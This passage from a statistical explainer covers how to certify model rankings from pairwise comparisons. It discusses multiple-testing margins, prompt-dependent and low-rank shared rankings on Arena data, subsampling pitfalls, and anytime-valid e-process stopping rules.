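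The calculation begins with each comparison's influence on each estimated gap. An unexpected win for C over D raises the gap between C and D considerably, raises the gap between C and E somewhat less, and barely changes the gap between A and B. A program draws one random number for each comparison from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. It multiplies all of that comparison's influences by this number, then adds up the results for each gap to get the gap's simulated error. Because a comparison's random number is the same for every gap, the simulated errors have the same correlations as the real ones. The program records the largest simulated error, measured in standard errors, and repeats the process several thousand times. The margin is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed.

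This procedure simulates errors in the gaps and uses the counting rule to determine the ranks, so it avoids the problem that ties cause for an ordinary bootstrap of ranks. But it relies on a large-sample approximation that Bonferroni's division of the error rate doesn't require.

The multiplier bootstrap saves more comparisons when the gaps are more strongly correlated. For all pairs in an even round robin of eight models, it lowers the margin from 38 points to about 37, which reduces the comparisons needed by about 5% and still leaves C and D unresolved. The saving is far larger for a new model on an established board. Suppose the new model has 1,000 votes and the scores of the 426 other models are known almost exactly. Nearly all the error in its 426 gaps is then shared, because it comes from the new model's own score. Bonferroni would require a margin of 3.85 standard errors, or 42 points,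 while the multiplier bootstrap would require little more than 1.96, or 22 points.

### What the correction costs

Without a correction for multiple testing, the gap between two models has to be 2.80 standard errors wide to be detected with 80% power. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many raises the margin from 1.96 to 3.26 standard errors and the detectable gap to 4.10. The evaluator therefore needs (4.10/2.80)², or about 2.1 times, as many comparisons to detect the same gap.

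For 30 models and 435 pairs, the factor is 2.8. For the 90,951 pairs on Arena's text board, it would be about 4.4. It grows slowly because large errors are so rare that a slightly wider margin is enough to cover many more tests. But the correction multiplies a total that already grows with the number of models. Detecting a 35-point gap in an even round robin of 30 models takes about 22,000 comparisons without the correction and 63,000 with it.

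The evaluator can reduce this cost by making fewer claims, provided the choice comes before the data.

| Claim fixed in advance | Tests | Margin (points) | Comparisons for 80% power at a 35-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is better than D | 1 | 24 | 5,400 |
| The rank of C | 7 | 33 | 8,600 |
| Which models are in the top three | 15 | 33 | 8,700 |
| The ranks of all eight models | 28 | 38 | 10,900 |

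The rank of C depends only on its gaps to the other seven models. For the top three, a model can receive a wrong verdict only if the data place one of the five outsiders significantly above one of the true top three. This can happen in 3 × 5 = 15 ways. The evaluator doesn't need to know which 15 pairs these are, and only one direction of each counts, so every test can be one-sided at level 0.05/15.

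With this 33-point margin, the 5,600 comparisons would place C in the top three and D outside it, with two points to spare. An evaluator who had committed to publishing only top-three verdicts could report that result. The evaluator in the example also wants to publish all eight rank intervals, so the 38-point margin applies and C and D remain unresolved.

Committing in advance matters because someone who decides to report a top three only after seeing a wide gap below third place has in effect considered every possible boundary. Similarly, an interval computed for one model is valid only for a reader who chose that model beforehand. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compares such intervals with ones that cover all the ranks at once, using the same data. The second kind are wider, but they remain valid for whichever models a reader picks out after seeing the ranking,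 so they are the kind needed by a buyer who scans a leaderboard for the winner. All of these margins also assume a single analysis after a planned number of comparisons, since repeated analyses add more chances for error.

A certified gap may still be too small to matter. The same paper therefore also tests an indifference zone, which counts one model as better only if its accuracy is at least two percentage points higher. With this rule, rank intervals that had been clearly separate overlap. In the example, requiring a lead of at least 10 Arena points would raise the margin from 38 to 48 points, and B, which leads D by 40 points, would join the unresolved models.

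### Ranks for particular kinds of prompt

The law firm cares about contracts, but an overall rank averages performance on contracts with performance on poems and Python code. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) extends the counting method to ranks that vary with the prompt. It gives each model a base score plus an adjustment for each feature of the prompt, such as its length or whether it involves code. For any chosen kind of prompt, these scores give the gaps between models, with intervals, and the count proceeds as before.

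They fitted this model to a public set of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, leaving out ties, for ten language models and ten prompt tags. These are some of the estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95% rank intervals in brackets:

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
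| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Some of the differences between tags are large. Qwen-Max is certified in the top four for code and in the bottom five for specificity, so its overall rank would mislead a buyer who cares about either one. But most of the intervals are wide. For math, ChatGPT-4o, Grok-4 and Qwen-Max could each hold any rank from first to seventh.

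The narrowest intervals need some caution. Each of the 100 intervals has 95% coverage for one model and one tag, so as many as five could be expected to miss the true rank. The interval that includes only first place for Grok-4 on specificity stands out partly because it is the most striking of the 100. Real prompts usually carry several tags, so a rank for a single tag also assumes that the adjustments for different tags add together.

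Avelar Menendez and colleagues studied how rankings change with prompt length, using rank intervals that hold for all models at once at any one length. They analysed five older models from a set of about 55,000 comparisons. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was certified first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last, while the order of the other two models remained uncertain. The intervals widened as prompts grew longer, and from 1,127 tokens every model's interval ran from 1 to 5. This probably reflects a lack of evidence about long prompts more than real equality between the models. The method assumes that each model's score changes linearly with prompt length, so small errors in the slopes become large errors in the scores for long prompts.

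### A tournament with few certified ranks

Evaluations of agents show that a few expensive comparisons can certify little. In *SWE-Duel*, Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 11 coding agents, each a language model paired with a harness, the software that gives it tools and runs its commands. In each turn, one agent adds a feature to a real code repository and hides a bug in it. The other agent reviews the change without being told that a bug exists, and wins if its revised version passes all the tests, including hidden ones for the bug. The agents alternate roles over a 30-turn match. The tournament's 50 matches, or 1,500 turns, cost $2,109 in model use.

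The main ranking is a Bradley-Terry fit to the 50 match results. GPT-5.5 with the Codex CLI harness came first and Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent second, but their 95% rank intervals were 1 to 5 and 1 to 6. The next four agents each had an interval of 1 to 7. The results did not separate any two neighbours in the ranking at the 95% level, but they did separate agents that were far apart. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 with the Claude Code harness came eighth with an interval of 7 to 9, entirely below the leader's.

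Minn and colleagues point to overlapping score intervals, which is a stricter test than one on the gap between scores and can make the ranking look less certain than it is. But they obtained their rank intervals by resampling matches and re-ranking the agents, the shortcut that gives intervals with too little coverage near ties. The true uncertainty about the leading group may well be larger than the published ranges suggest.

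Separating the top two would take a far larger tournament. Their scores differ by 0.36 on the logit scale, or about 63 Arena points. Detecting that gap with 80% power takes at least 2,400 matches under the budget rule for an even round robin of 11 entrants. This would cost about $63,000 at the tournament's average of $26 a match. Correcting for all 55 pairs would raise the cost to nearly $140,000.

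When Minn and colleagues refitted the scores to all 1,500 turns, counting each turn as a separate comparison, the rank intervals became wider. Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent moved into first place with an interval of 1 to 8, and GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI dropped to fourth, with 1 to 9. The reviewing agent won 88% of turns, so most turns provide little information about which agent is stronger. Many turns also share a task, because every opponent of an agent faces the same set of hidden bugs. In one extreme case, nine of the ten turns that Nemotron 3 Ultra won as the author of a bug came from a single task.

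## How certification falls as comparisons are removed

The 5,600 comparisons in the example are enough to settle, for six of the eight models, whether each is in the top three. To estimate how many of those verdicts would hold with less data, an evaluator planning a smaller evaluation can discard some of the comparisons and recompute the certificates.

### A subsampling study

The evaluator keeps a random fraction f of the comparisons, then refits the scores and derives rank intervals and certificates from those comparisons alone. The evaluator repeats this with a few hundred random subsets at each of several fractions, then plots certification rate, interval width, and coverage against f. The certification rate is the share of subsets that yield a certificate, and the width is the number of ranks an interval spans. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the model's rank in the full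 data, which is used because its true rank is unknown.

A simplified version of the analysis doesn't require random subsets. It keeps the eight fitted scores fixed and changes only the margin needed to certify a pair. Standard errors grow in proportion to 1/√f, where f is the fraction of comparisons kept, so the margin does too. With half the comparisons, it rises from 38 points to 54.

| f | Comparisons | Margin (points) | Models settled | Average ranks per interval |
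|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 | 38 | 6 (A, B, E, F, G, H) | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 4,480 | 43 | 4 (A, F, G, H) | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 54 | 3 (A, G, H) | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 1,120 | 86 | 2 (G, H) | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 560 | 121 | 0 | 7.5 |

The point order is the same in every row, so a leaderboard showing only scores would look as good with 560 comparisons as with 5,600. The certificates disappear in steps as the margin exceeds particular gaps between scores. Removing a tenth of the comparisons raises the margin to 40.5 points, and B and E become unresolved together because B's lead over D and C's lead over E are both 40 points. At f = 0.5, A remains certified by less than a point.

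In real subsets, the scores also change. When the evaluator keeps a fifth of the data, C's lead over D averages 35 points with a standard deviation of about 25, and D scores higher than C in about 8% of subsets. A's verdict at f = 0.5 is so close that about half of all random halves would leave A unresolved. A full study therefore reports a rate over many subsets.

### Sharing data across tasks

Splitting a leaderboard by task has much the same effect as reducing the number of comparisons. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li and colleagues studied how much of the loss an evaluator can recover by sharing data across tasks. They took the public set of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, kept the 30 models that appeared most often, and sorted the prompts into ten tasks such as mathematics and creative writing. This left 81,150 comparisons, or about 19 per pair of models per task if spread evenly.

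The usual approach fits a Bradley-Terry model to each task separately, which requires 29 free scores per task, or 290 in all. Merging the tasks would require only 29, but would hide any differences between them. Li and colleagues instead put the unknown scores in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and assumed that this table has low rank. In a table of rank 3, each model has three hidden strengths, each task has three weights, and a model's score on a task is the sum of its strengths, each multiplied by the task's weight for that strength. If a task weights the three strengths 1, 0.5 and 0, a model with strengths of 40, 20 and 70 points scores 50 on it. A rank-3 table of this size has only 108 free numbers, and every comparison on any task helps to estimate them.

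The first fit uses a third of the data to find the table that makes the verdicts most probable, subject to a penalty on the table's complexity. The penalty, called the nuclear norm, is the sum of the sizes of the patterns that make up the table, and it shrinks weak patterns to zero. The table is accurate on average, but a few cells can be far off, and one bad cell near the boundary is enough to change the top K.

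The method then corrects individual cells of the score table in two rounds. The first round uses the second third of the data. It keeps the task weights from the first fit and re-estimates each model's strengths from that model's own comparisons, using a regression with three unknowns. The regression takes each opponent's score from the first fit, so that a model doesn't look weak just because it faced strong opponents. The second round uses the last third of the data to re-estimate each task's weights while holding the models' strengths fixed. Multiplying strengths by weights gives the final table of scores.

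The penalty and the refinement leave some bias in the scores, so the intervals need a further correction. The method divides the comparisons into folds, six in the simulations, and fits the table to all but one, leaving out each fold in turn. It then compares each fit's predictions with the verdicts in the fold left out. If judges in that fold preferred C to D more often than predicted, the method raises the estimated gap between C and D. The adjustment is a weighted average of the prediction errors, with the most weight on the comparisons most informative about that gap. The multiplier bootstrap and the count of certified pairs then produce rank intervals from the corrected gaps, as before.

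Li and colleagues proved that the largest error in any cell shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the larger of the number of tasks and the number of models. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with d, whereas with separate fits it grows with the number of tasks multiplied by the number of models.

### What sharing gained on Arena data

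Li and colleagues built a reference ranking by fitting each task separately, using all the data. They then subsampled the comparisons and measured the share of the top K places that went to the wrong models, averaged over the ten tasks. Choosing models at random would get 83% of the top five and 67% of the top ten wrong.

| f | Comparisons | Top 5 wrong, shared fit | Top 5 wrong, separate fits | Top 10 wrong, shared fit | Top 10 wrong, separate fits |
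|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,623 | 57.7% | 65.4% | 41.1% | 47.7% |
| 0.05 | 4,057 | 46.3% | 52.8% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.10 | 8,115 | 36.4% | 42.7% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| 0.20 | 16,230 | 29.4% | 33.3% | 20.5% | 23.3% |
| 0.50 | 40,575 | 22.1% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 13.4% |

Up to f = 0.2 the shared fit is better, though its advantage is smaller than it looks from the percentages. By interpolation between the rows, separate fits would need about 1.6 times as many comparisons to match the shared fit's top-five error at f = 0.1, and about 1.3 times as many at f = 0.2. Even with 16,230 comparisons, both methods get about three of every ten top-five places wrong.

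Li and colleagues recorded how often each method certified one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as one of the top ten of the 30 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on mathematics in the reference.

| f | Certified, shared fit | Certified, separate fit | Ranks in interval, shared | Ranks in interval, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 0% | 15.9 | 21.6 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 16% | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 10.5 | 12.1 |
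| 1 | 100% | 100% | 7.4 | 6.1 |

The zero in the first row is unsurprising. A fifth of the 6,583 mathematics comparisons is about 1,300. With that many comparisons among 30 models, the standard error of a gap is about 50 Arena points, and correcting for 29 opponents raises the margin to about 160. To certify Gemini in the top ten, the evaluator has to certify that 20 of the other 29 models are worse. Few of them are 160 points behind, since Gemini's mathematics score in the full data is only about 120 points above the average model's. With all 6,583 comparisons, the margin is about 70 points.

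Li and colleagues also made a stronger claim, computing intervals for Gemini that should hold on all ten tasks at once. For these intervals, the table gives the share of cases in which the method determined whether Gemini was in the top ten, counting each task in each trial as one case.

| f | Settled, shared fit | Settled, separate fits | Ranks in interval, shared | Ranks in interval, separate | Coverage, shared |
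|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 4% | 17.4 | 23.2 | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 12% | 12.7 | 19.6 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 27% | 7.9 | 15.1 | 98.4% |
| 1 | 87% | 61% | 6.7 | 9.1 | 95.8% |

By this measure, the shared fit certifies more with half the comparisons than separate fits do with all of them. The difference is clearest on analytical prompts, where separate fits never certified Gemini in the top ten at any fraction, while the shared fit did so in every trial at f = 1.

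The gains were larger in simulations with 50 tasks and 50 models, where the true scores had rank 5 by construction. With 16,000 comparisons, or 320 per task, the shared fit correctly settled whether a randomly chosen model was in the top ten in 29% of cases, against 8% for separate fits. Its top-five error was 33.9% with 8,000 comparisons, lower than the 36.0% for separate fits with 32,000. Much of the difference between the two settings comes from the number of unknowns, which sharing cuts from 2,450 to 470 in the simulation, a factor of about five, but by a factor of less than three on the Arena data.

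An earlier paper, *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026), used the same 81,150 comparisons to estimate individual quantities, such as the chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 on mathematics. Across four such quantities, the estimates from separate fits varied 1.24 times as much as those from a shared fit at f = 0.2, and about 1.5 times as much at f = 0.1 and f = 0.05. At a ratio of 1.5, separate fits would need 2.25 times as many comparisons to match the shared fit's precision.

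At f = 0.02 the ratio jumped to 5.5 because the separate fits were failing. The smallest task, general coding, had about 54 comparisons for 30 models at that point, and a model that wins all of its three or four comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. The shared fit remained usable, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value only 91.5% of the time.

### When sharing misleads

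Sharing works if a few patterns account for most of the differences between models. In the Arena data, three patterns account for about 95% of the squared scores in the full-data table. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that using two patterns gave the best predictions of missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also found a small number of shared factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. However, benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about human preferences.

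Single cells can have large errors even at 95%, because the remaining 5% of the squared scores corresponds to a typical deviation of more than a fifth of a typical score. Some of that deviation is noise in the separate fits and some may be real, but a single table of scores isn't enough to separate the two.

The theory also assumes that comparisons are spread fairly evenly over tasks and pairs, and that the evaluator knows the sampling probabilities. Arena's traffic doesn't quite fit these assumptions. Technical coding has 19,091 comparisons, about seven times as many as general coding. Estimating the sampling probabilities from the data made almost no difference in the simulations in Li and colleagues' earlier paper, so the uneven counts are probably the bigger problem. The scores for a task with little data come mostly from patterns that the larger tasks determine.

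A model with an unusual profile is harder to handle. Sharing can accommodate a model that is strong at code and weak at prose, as long as other models differ along similar lines. It works badly when a model has a strength on one task that nothing else in the data predicts. *Low Rank for Rank* excludes this case from its guarantees by requiring that no pattern depend too heavily on a single model or task.

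A rank-3 fit to ten tasks and 30 models has 108 free numbers to describe 290, so on average it keeps very roughly 108/290, or 37%, of a small deviation confined to one cell. If a model is 100 points better at contracts than its other results suggest, the shared fit would show an advantage of about 37 points. The exact figure depends on the model and the task, and the fit could use one of its three patterns to describe a large enough deviation. The correction step doesn't restore the missing points, because it adjusts the estimate only in directions that a rank-3 table allows, so the interval narrows around the wrong value as comparisons accumulate.

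This matters to the law firm because it may be looking for such a model. The firm can check by also fitting the contract comparisons separately. If the separate interval for a gap excludes the shared estimate, the firm should use the separate fit or a higher rank. If the separate interval is too wide to exclude anything, a certificate from the shared fit depends on the assumption that the model has no peculiar strength or weakness at contracts. The certificate for Gemini on analytical prompts depends on the same kind of assumption. It may well be right, since Gemini is among the top three on every task in the reference, but the analytical comparisons alone did not establish it.

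### Weighing the Arena results

The reference ranking is a separate fit to all the data, so measuring error against it favours separate fits more as f rises. At f = 1, a separate fit has zero error by construction, while a shared fit would show errors even if it were closer to the truth. This may explain why separate fits have the lower top-K error at f = 0.5. They may also be more accurate there, because a rank-3 table omits real differences that half of the data is enough to estimate. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

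For a fairer test, the evaluator would split the comparisons into two halves, fit both methods to one half, and score them against separate fits to the other. The noise in that second half is unrelated to either method's errors. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing a method's ranking from few trials with both an outside standard and the same method's ranking from all trials.

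On mathematics at f = 1, the separate fit also gives the narrower interval, 6.1 ranks compared with 7.4 with sharing. Sharing helps little when a task has enough comparisons. It does better in the ten-task result because many of those tasks have less data than mathematics.

Both methods' intervals had 100% coverage on mathematics at every fraction. The target was 95%, so the intervals were probably wider than necessary. In the simulation, the shared fit's intervals also had 100% coverage and spanned 37 of the 50 possible ranks on average. Gemini's mathematics rank is a particularly weak test of coverage, because its interval can miss rank 1 only if the method certifies another model as better than Gemini, the clear leader.

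With ten tasks, coverage for the shared fit falls from 99.8% to 95.8% as data are added, as one would expect if the intervals were narrowing around slightly wrong scores. The 95.8% is an average over tasks, but the claim is that all ten intervals hold at once at least 95% of the time. If the misses fell in different trials, as many as 42% of the trials would contain one. Li and colleagues don't report how often all ten held at once.

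Gemini is also an easy case because it ranks in the top three. Certifying it as one of the top ten doesn't require telling it apart from closely matched models, and sharing information across tasks carries little risk for a model that is strong on all of them. A model that is ninth on one task and fifteenth on another would test both the method's usefulness and its error rate. The simulation used randomly chosen models, so its 29% against 8% is a better guide to a typical model, but only where the low-rank assumption is exactly true.

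Finally, the 200 trials per setting that Li and colleagues summarise come from a smaller number of runs, which they resampled. They don't give the number of runs, but every certification rate for mathematics is a multiple of 2% and every rate for the ten tasks is a multiple of 0.2%, as 50 runs would produce. With 50 runs, a rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about ±14 percentage points. The measured rise from 50% to 52% between f = 0.3 and f = 0.5 could therefore reflect a real rise of 20 points. The difference between 22% and 0% at f = 0.2 is too large to be noise of this kind.

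### Why large subsets look too stable

A subset resembles the full data partly because it is made of the same comparisons. Suppose that n comparisons estimate a gap with variance V/n. A fresh evaluation with fn comparisons would miss the true gap with variance V/(fn). A subsampling study measures something else, the distance between the subset's estimate and the full-data estimate. The variance of that distance is

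V/(fn) − V/n = (1 − f) × V/(fn)

The factor 1 − f is the finite population correction. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that it reduces the standard error by 5% at f = 0.1 and 29% at f = 0.5. The standard error is 68% smaller at f = 0.9 and zero at f = 1. In the example, where B leads C by five points, C overtakes B in about 11% of random subsets that keep 90% of the data. If B's true lead were exactly five points, C would come out ahead in about 35% of fresh evaluations of the same size.

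At f = 1, every subset is the whole data set. In simulated tournaments of 30 items, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that agreement between subsampled rankings rose from about 0.55 with a fifth of the pairs to 1 with all of them, even though the comparisons were equally noisy throughout. The 100% certification on mathematics at f = 1 needs the same caution because it comes from one data set analysed repeatedly with different random splits. Another 81,150 comparisons might not certify Gemini every time.

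The correction also raises coverage. If the evaluator draws subsets without replacement, even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals should contain the full-data value more than 95% of the time. The separate fits in the earlier paper by Li and colleagues follow this prediction closely.

| f | Coverage expected from overlap | Observed, separate fits | Observed, shared fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97.2% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
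| 0.10 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| 0.05 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 0.02 | 95.2% | 94.7% | 91.5% |

At f = 0.5, the expected coverage would be 99.4%, so coverage above 95% in a subsampling study doesn't by itself show that a method is conservative.

Published stability curves are easy to misread for the same reason. *RoboColosseum* (2026) ranked eight robot-control systems from 5,699 comparisons made at 124 sites, then drew 200 random subsets at each sample size. On average, subsets of 1,123 comparisons put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data, and subsets of 4,755 reached 95%. But 4,755 is 83% of all the comparisons, so the distance from the full-data estimate is only about 41% of a fresh evaluation's typical error. The study also split the sites into halves with no data in common. The two halves agreed on about 85% of pairs for two types of robot but only 59% for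 a third, where chance would give 50%. Each half contained data for only one type of robot, so smaller samples explain part of the drop. Splitting by site also exposes differences between locations, which random subsets mix together. *RoboColosseum* describes its stability results as relative to the full-data leaderboard.

The overlap between a subset of comparisons and the full set can make a budget look sufficient when it isn't. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared subsets with the full set to decide how many of the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 paintings experts should judge. With a model judging in place of the experts, scores from 612 random pairs had a correlation of 0.989 with scores from all the pairs. If the noise is independent between pairs, a correlation of r between a random half and the whole implies a correlation of 2r² − 1 between two separate halves, which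 is about 0.96 here. That is still high, and the budget seems reasonable for scoring paintings. The difference would matter for certifying close ranks, because a correlation of 0.96 leaves about four times as much variation unexplained as one of 0.989.

Drawing more subsets doesn't remove the problem, because the subsets also overlap with one another. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026) notes that two random subsets share Nf² of the N comparisons on average. In the example, two subsets that each keep half the data share an average of 1,400 of their 2,800 comparisons. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) shows that a rate estimated from subsets with f = 1/25 is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as one from 25 independent trials. By the same rule, f = 0.2 guarantees the accuracy of only five trials, however many subsets the evaluator draws. The actual accuracy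 may be better, but a certification rate from 200 overlapping subsets shouldn't get the error bar of 200 independent evaluations.

For scores, an evaluator can undo the effect by dividing the variance across subsets by 1 − f, as *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (2024) does. *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations* (2018) cites advice to take the correction into account once f reaches 0.1. This division doesn't work for ranks or certificates, because they change in jumps. For these, the evaluator can use a reference far larger than the subsets. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) compared rankings from 10 to 1,000 comparisons per pair with one based on 100,000 per pair, so the overlap was negligible. Few evaluators who pay human judges can afford that many comparisons. A cheaper option is to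 draw the fn comparisons with replacement, so that some appear twice. The scores then vary around the full-data scores as much as scores from a fresh evaluation would vary around the true scores.

### From a pilot to a larger budget

An evaluator who has run a pilot usually wants to know what more data would do, but subsampling only shows the effect of having less. Extending the certification curve by eye is unreliable. On mathematics, the separate fit certified Gemini in 16% of trials at f = 0.3 and 32% at f = 0.5. A straight line through those points predicts 72% at f = 1, where the observed rate was 100%. The same method predicts 57% for the shared fit, and the observed rate was again 100%. Certification rates tend to stay near zero while the margin is much wider than the gaps, climb quickly as the two become similar in size, and then level off.

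Widths of rank intervals follow no simple rule, because they depend on how many models lie within the margin. Standard errors of scores are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so the evaluator can extrapolate them and calculate the certificates from them. The evaluator can quickly check the rule on the pilot by comparing the error bars on the full data with those on a random quarter, which should be about twice as wide. If they are much more than twice as wide, the quarter is probably too sparse for a stable fit, and the evaluator should repeat the check with a half.

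The remaining difficulty is that the pilot's gaps are estimates. If the example's 5,600 comparisons serve as the pilot, C leads D by 35 points with a standard error of 12.3. The table shows the chance that a new evaluation, again correcting for all 28 pairs, would certify C above D. The middle column assumes that the true gap is exactly 35 points. The last column averages over the true gaps that are plausible after the pilot, treating all gaps as equally likely beforehand.

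| Comparisons in the new evaluation | Margin (points) | Chance if the gap is exactly 35 | Chance allowing for the pilot's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 38 | 39% | 42% |
| 11,200 | 27 | 82% | 70% |
| 22,400 | 19 | 99.5% | 87% |
| 56,000 | 12 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

Doubling the budget looks worthwhile in the middle column but riskier in the last. If the true gap were 20 points, which the pilot doesn't rule out, 11,200 comparisons would certify C only about a fifth of the time. The true gap is also likely to be smaller than the observed one if the evaluator picked this boundary because the pilot showed a wide gap there.

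For a question that involves several gaps, the evaluator can get the same answer by simulation. Each round draws a plausible set of true scores from the pilot's estimates and their errors, generates verdicts for the planned number of comparisons, and computes the certificates. The planned certification rate is the share of rounds in which an answer is certified. With a shared fit, the simulation should also include a few models with unusual task profiles, because verdicts generated from the fitted low-rank table cannot show that the table is wrong.

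## Stopping early without inflating the error rate

The 38-point margin for the eight models is valid only if the results are analyzed once, after all 5,600 comparisons. Few evaluators wait that long to look. A law firm that pays a lawyer 20 dollars per comparison has good reason to check the results every week and stop once a winner seems clear. With ordinary confidence intervals, repeatedly checking and stopping this way can raise the error rate far above the stated 5%.

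### Why repeated looks cause errors

Suppose C and D are equally good. C's observed lead drifts up and down as verdicts arrive, and an evaluator who checks often has many chances to see it when it is far from zero. If the evaluator stops then, they never collect the later verdicts that would have corrected the error. For a single pair, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false winner from 5% to about 14%, and ten checks to about 19%. With unlimited data and unlimited checks, the evaluator is certain to declare a false winner eventually.

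In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. They recomputed the rank intervals at 200 evenly spaced looks, using Holm's method at a nominal error rate of 5%. With an exact test for each pair, 30% of runs included at least one false claim that one model was better than another. With a test based on the normal approximation, 51% did. Their proposed method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs. Both ordinary tests had error rates below 4% when used for a single planned look, so the repeated looks caused the high error rates.

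Six exact ties are close to the worst case. When the simulated models were only nearly tied, with some accuracies 0.4 percentage points apart, the two error rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7%. On recorded results for twenty strong models, where most gaps are wider, checking suitable tests repeatedly led to a false claim in at most 4% of runs. The risk of a false claim is therefore greatest when models are almost equal in quality, and an evaluator can't tell beforehand whether they are that close.

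### Betting on each comparison

An e-process measures evidence in a way that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. To test whether C is better than D, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on C in every comparison between the two. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of current wealth at even odds, which gives this update rule:

- if C wins, new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ)
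- if D wins, new wealth = old wealth × (1 − λ)

A tie leaves the wealth unchanged. With λ = 0.1, three wins and a loss turn 1 into 1.1³ × 0.9, or about 1.20.

If C is no better than D, each bet is fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, uses this fact to limit errors. The chance of the wealth ever reaching W is at most 1/W. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching W. The expected wealth is still at most 1, but it is also at least W times the chance of getting there, so that chance can't exceed 1/W.

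The evaluator therefore certifies C as better once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate, so a 5% error rate gives a threshold of 20. Ville's inequality covers the whole history of the wealth, which makes the method anytime-valid, meaning that the evaluator can check the wealth after every verdict and stop at any point.

Another gambler bets on D. Eight models need 56 gamblers, one for each ordered pair, and with a Bonferroni correction, each gambler's wealth has to reach 56/0.05 = 1,120.

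The gambler backing C must have no advantage when C is no better than D. Whatever the earlier verdicts were, the next one must then be no more likely to favour C than D. Drawing prompts at random from the mix that the evaluator cares about ensures this. If the firm's first 300 prompts instead all concern leases, and C is better on leases, the gambler could reach the threshold even if D is better overall. Anytime-valid methods do not protect against a badly ordered set of prompts, or against a judge who always prefers long answers.

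### How many comparisons it takes

On a logarithmic scale, each win adds ln(1 + λ) to the gambler's wealth and each loss adds ln(1 − λ), which is negative. If C's true win rate is p, the average gain per comparison is p × ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − λ). This is largest when λ = 2p − 1, the ideal bet, and the gain is then

g = p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2(1 − p))

Log wealth starts at zero and has to reach ln(1/α). Dividing the distance by the average step gives the expected number of comparisons:

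n = ln(1/α)/g

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use e-processes inside a sorting method and proved a version of this formula that also covers the choice of prompts.

Correcting for 56 ordered pairs replaces ln(1/α) with ln(1,120) = 7.02. A beats H in 69% of comparisons, which gives g = 0.075, so ranking that pair takes about 94 direct comparisons. C beats D in 55%, which gives g = 0.00505, so that pair takes about 1,400. For a win rate of ½ + δ with small δ, g is close to 2δ², so the inverse-square rule still applies. A fixed test of C against D with the same correction would need about 1,560 direct comparisons for 80% power.

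The 1,400 is an average, and individual runs vary widely. By a standard approximation, about one run in ten would finish within 650 comparisons, and one in ten would take more than 2,350. Runs tend to finish early when C happens to win more often than its true strength predicts. To reach the threshold at 650 comparisons, C has to win 58% of them, which suggests a gap of 55 points when the true gap is 35. The evaluator can still certify that C is better, but shouldn't publish the gap measured at an early stop as if the number of comparisons had been fixed in advance.

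The ideal bet depends on the win rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. Betting too much is worse than betting too little. For C against D, the ideal stake is 10% of wealth, and a gambler who stakes 25% every time goes broke in the long run even though C is better. In a simulation of six close models by Khosravi and Huo, a fixed stake of 25% certified an average of only 7.0 of the 15 true orderings after 20,000 questions.

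To fix this, they divide the starting wealth equally among five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%, and add up their fortunes. This mixture certified 14.0 of the 15 orderings. For C against D, the 12% gambler does nearly as well as the ideal one but starts with only a fifth of the wealth, so the average number of comparisons rises from 1,400 to at most about 1,800. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues instead set each stake from the win rate observed so far. A poor choice of stakes means more comparisons are needed, but it doesn't raise the error rate as long as the gambler chooses each stake before seeing the verdict.

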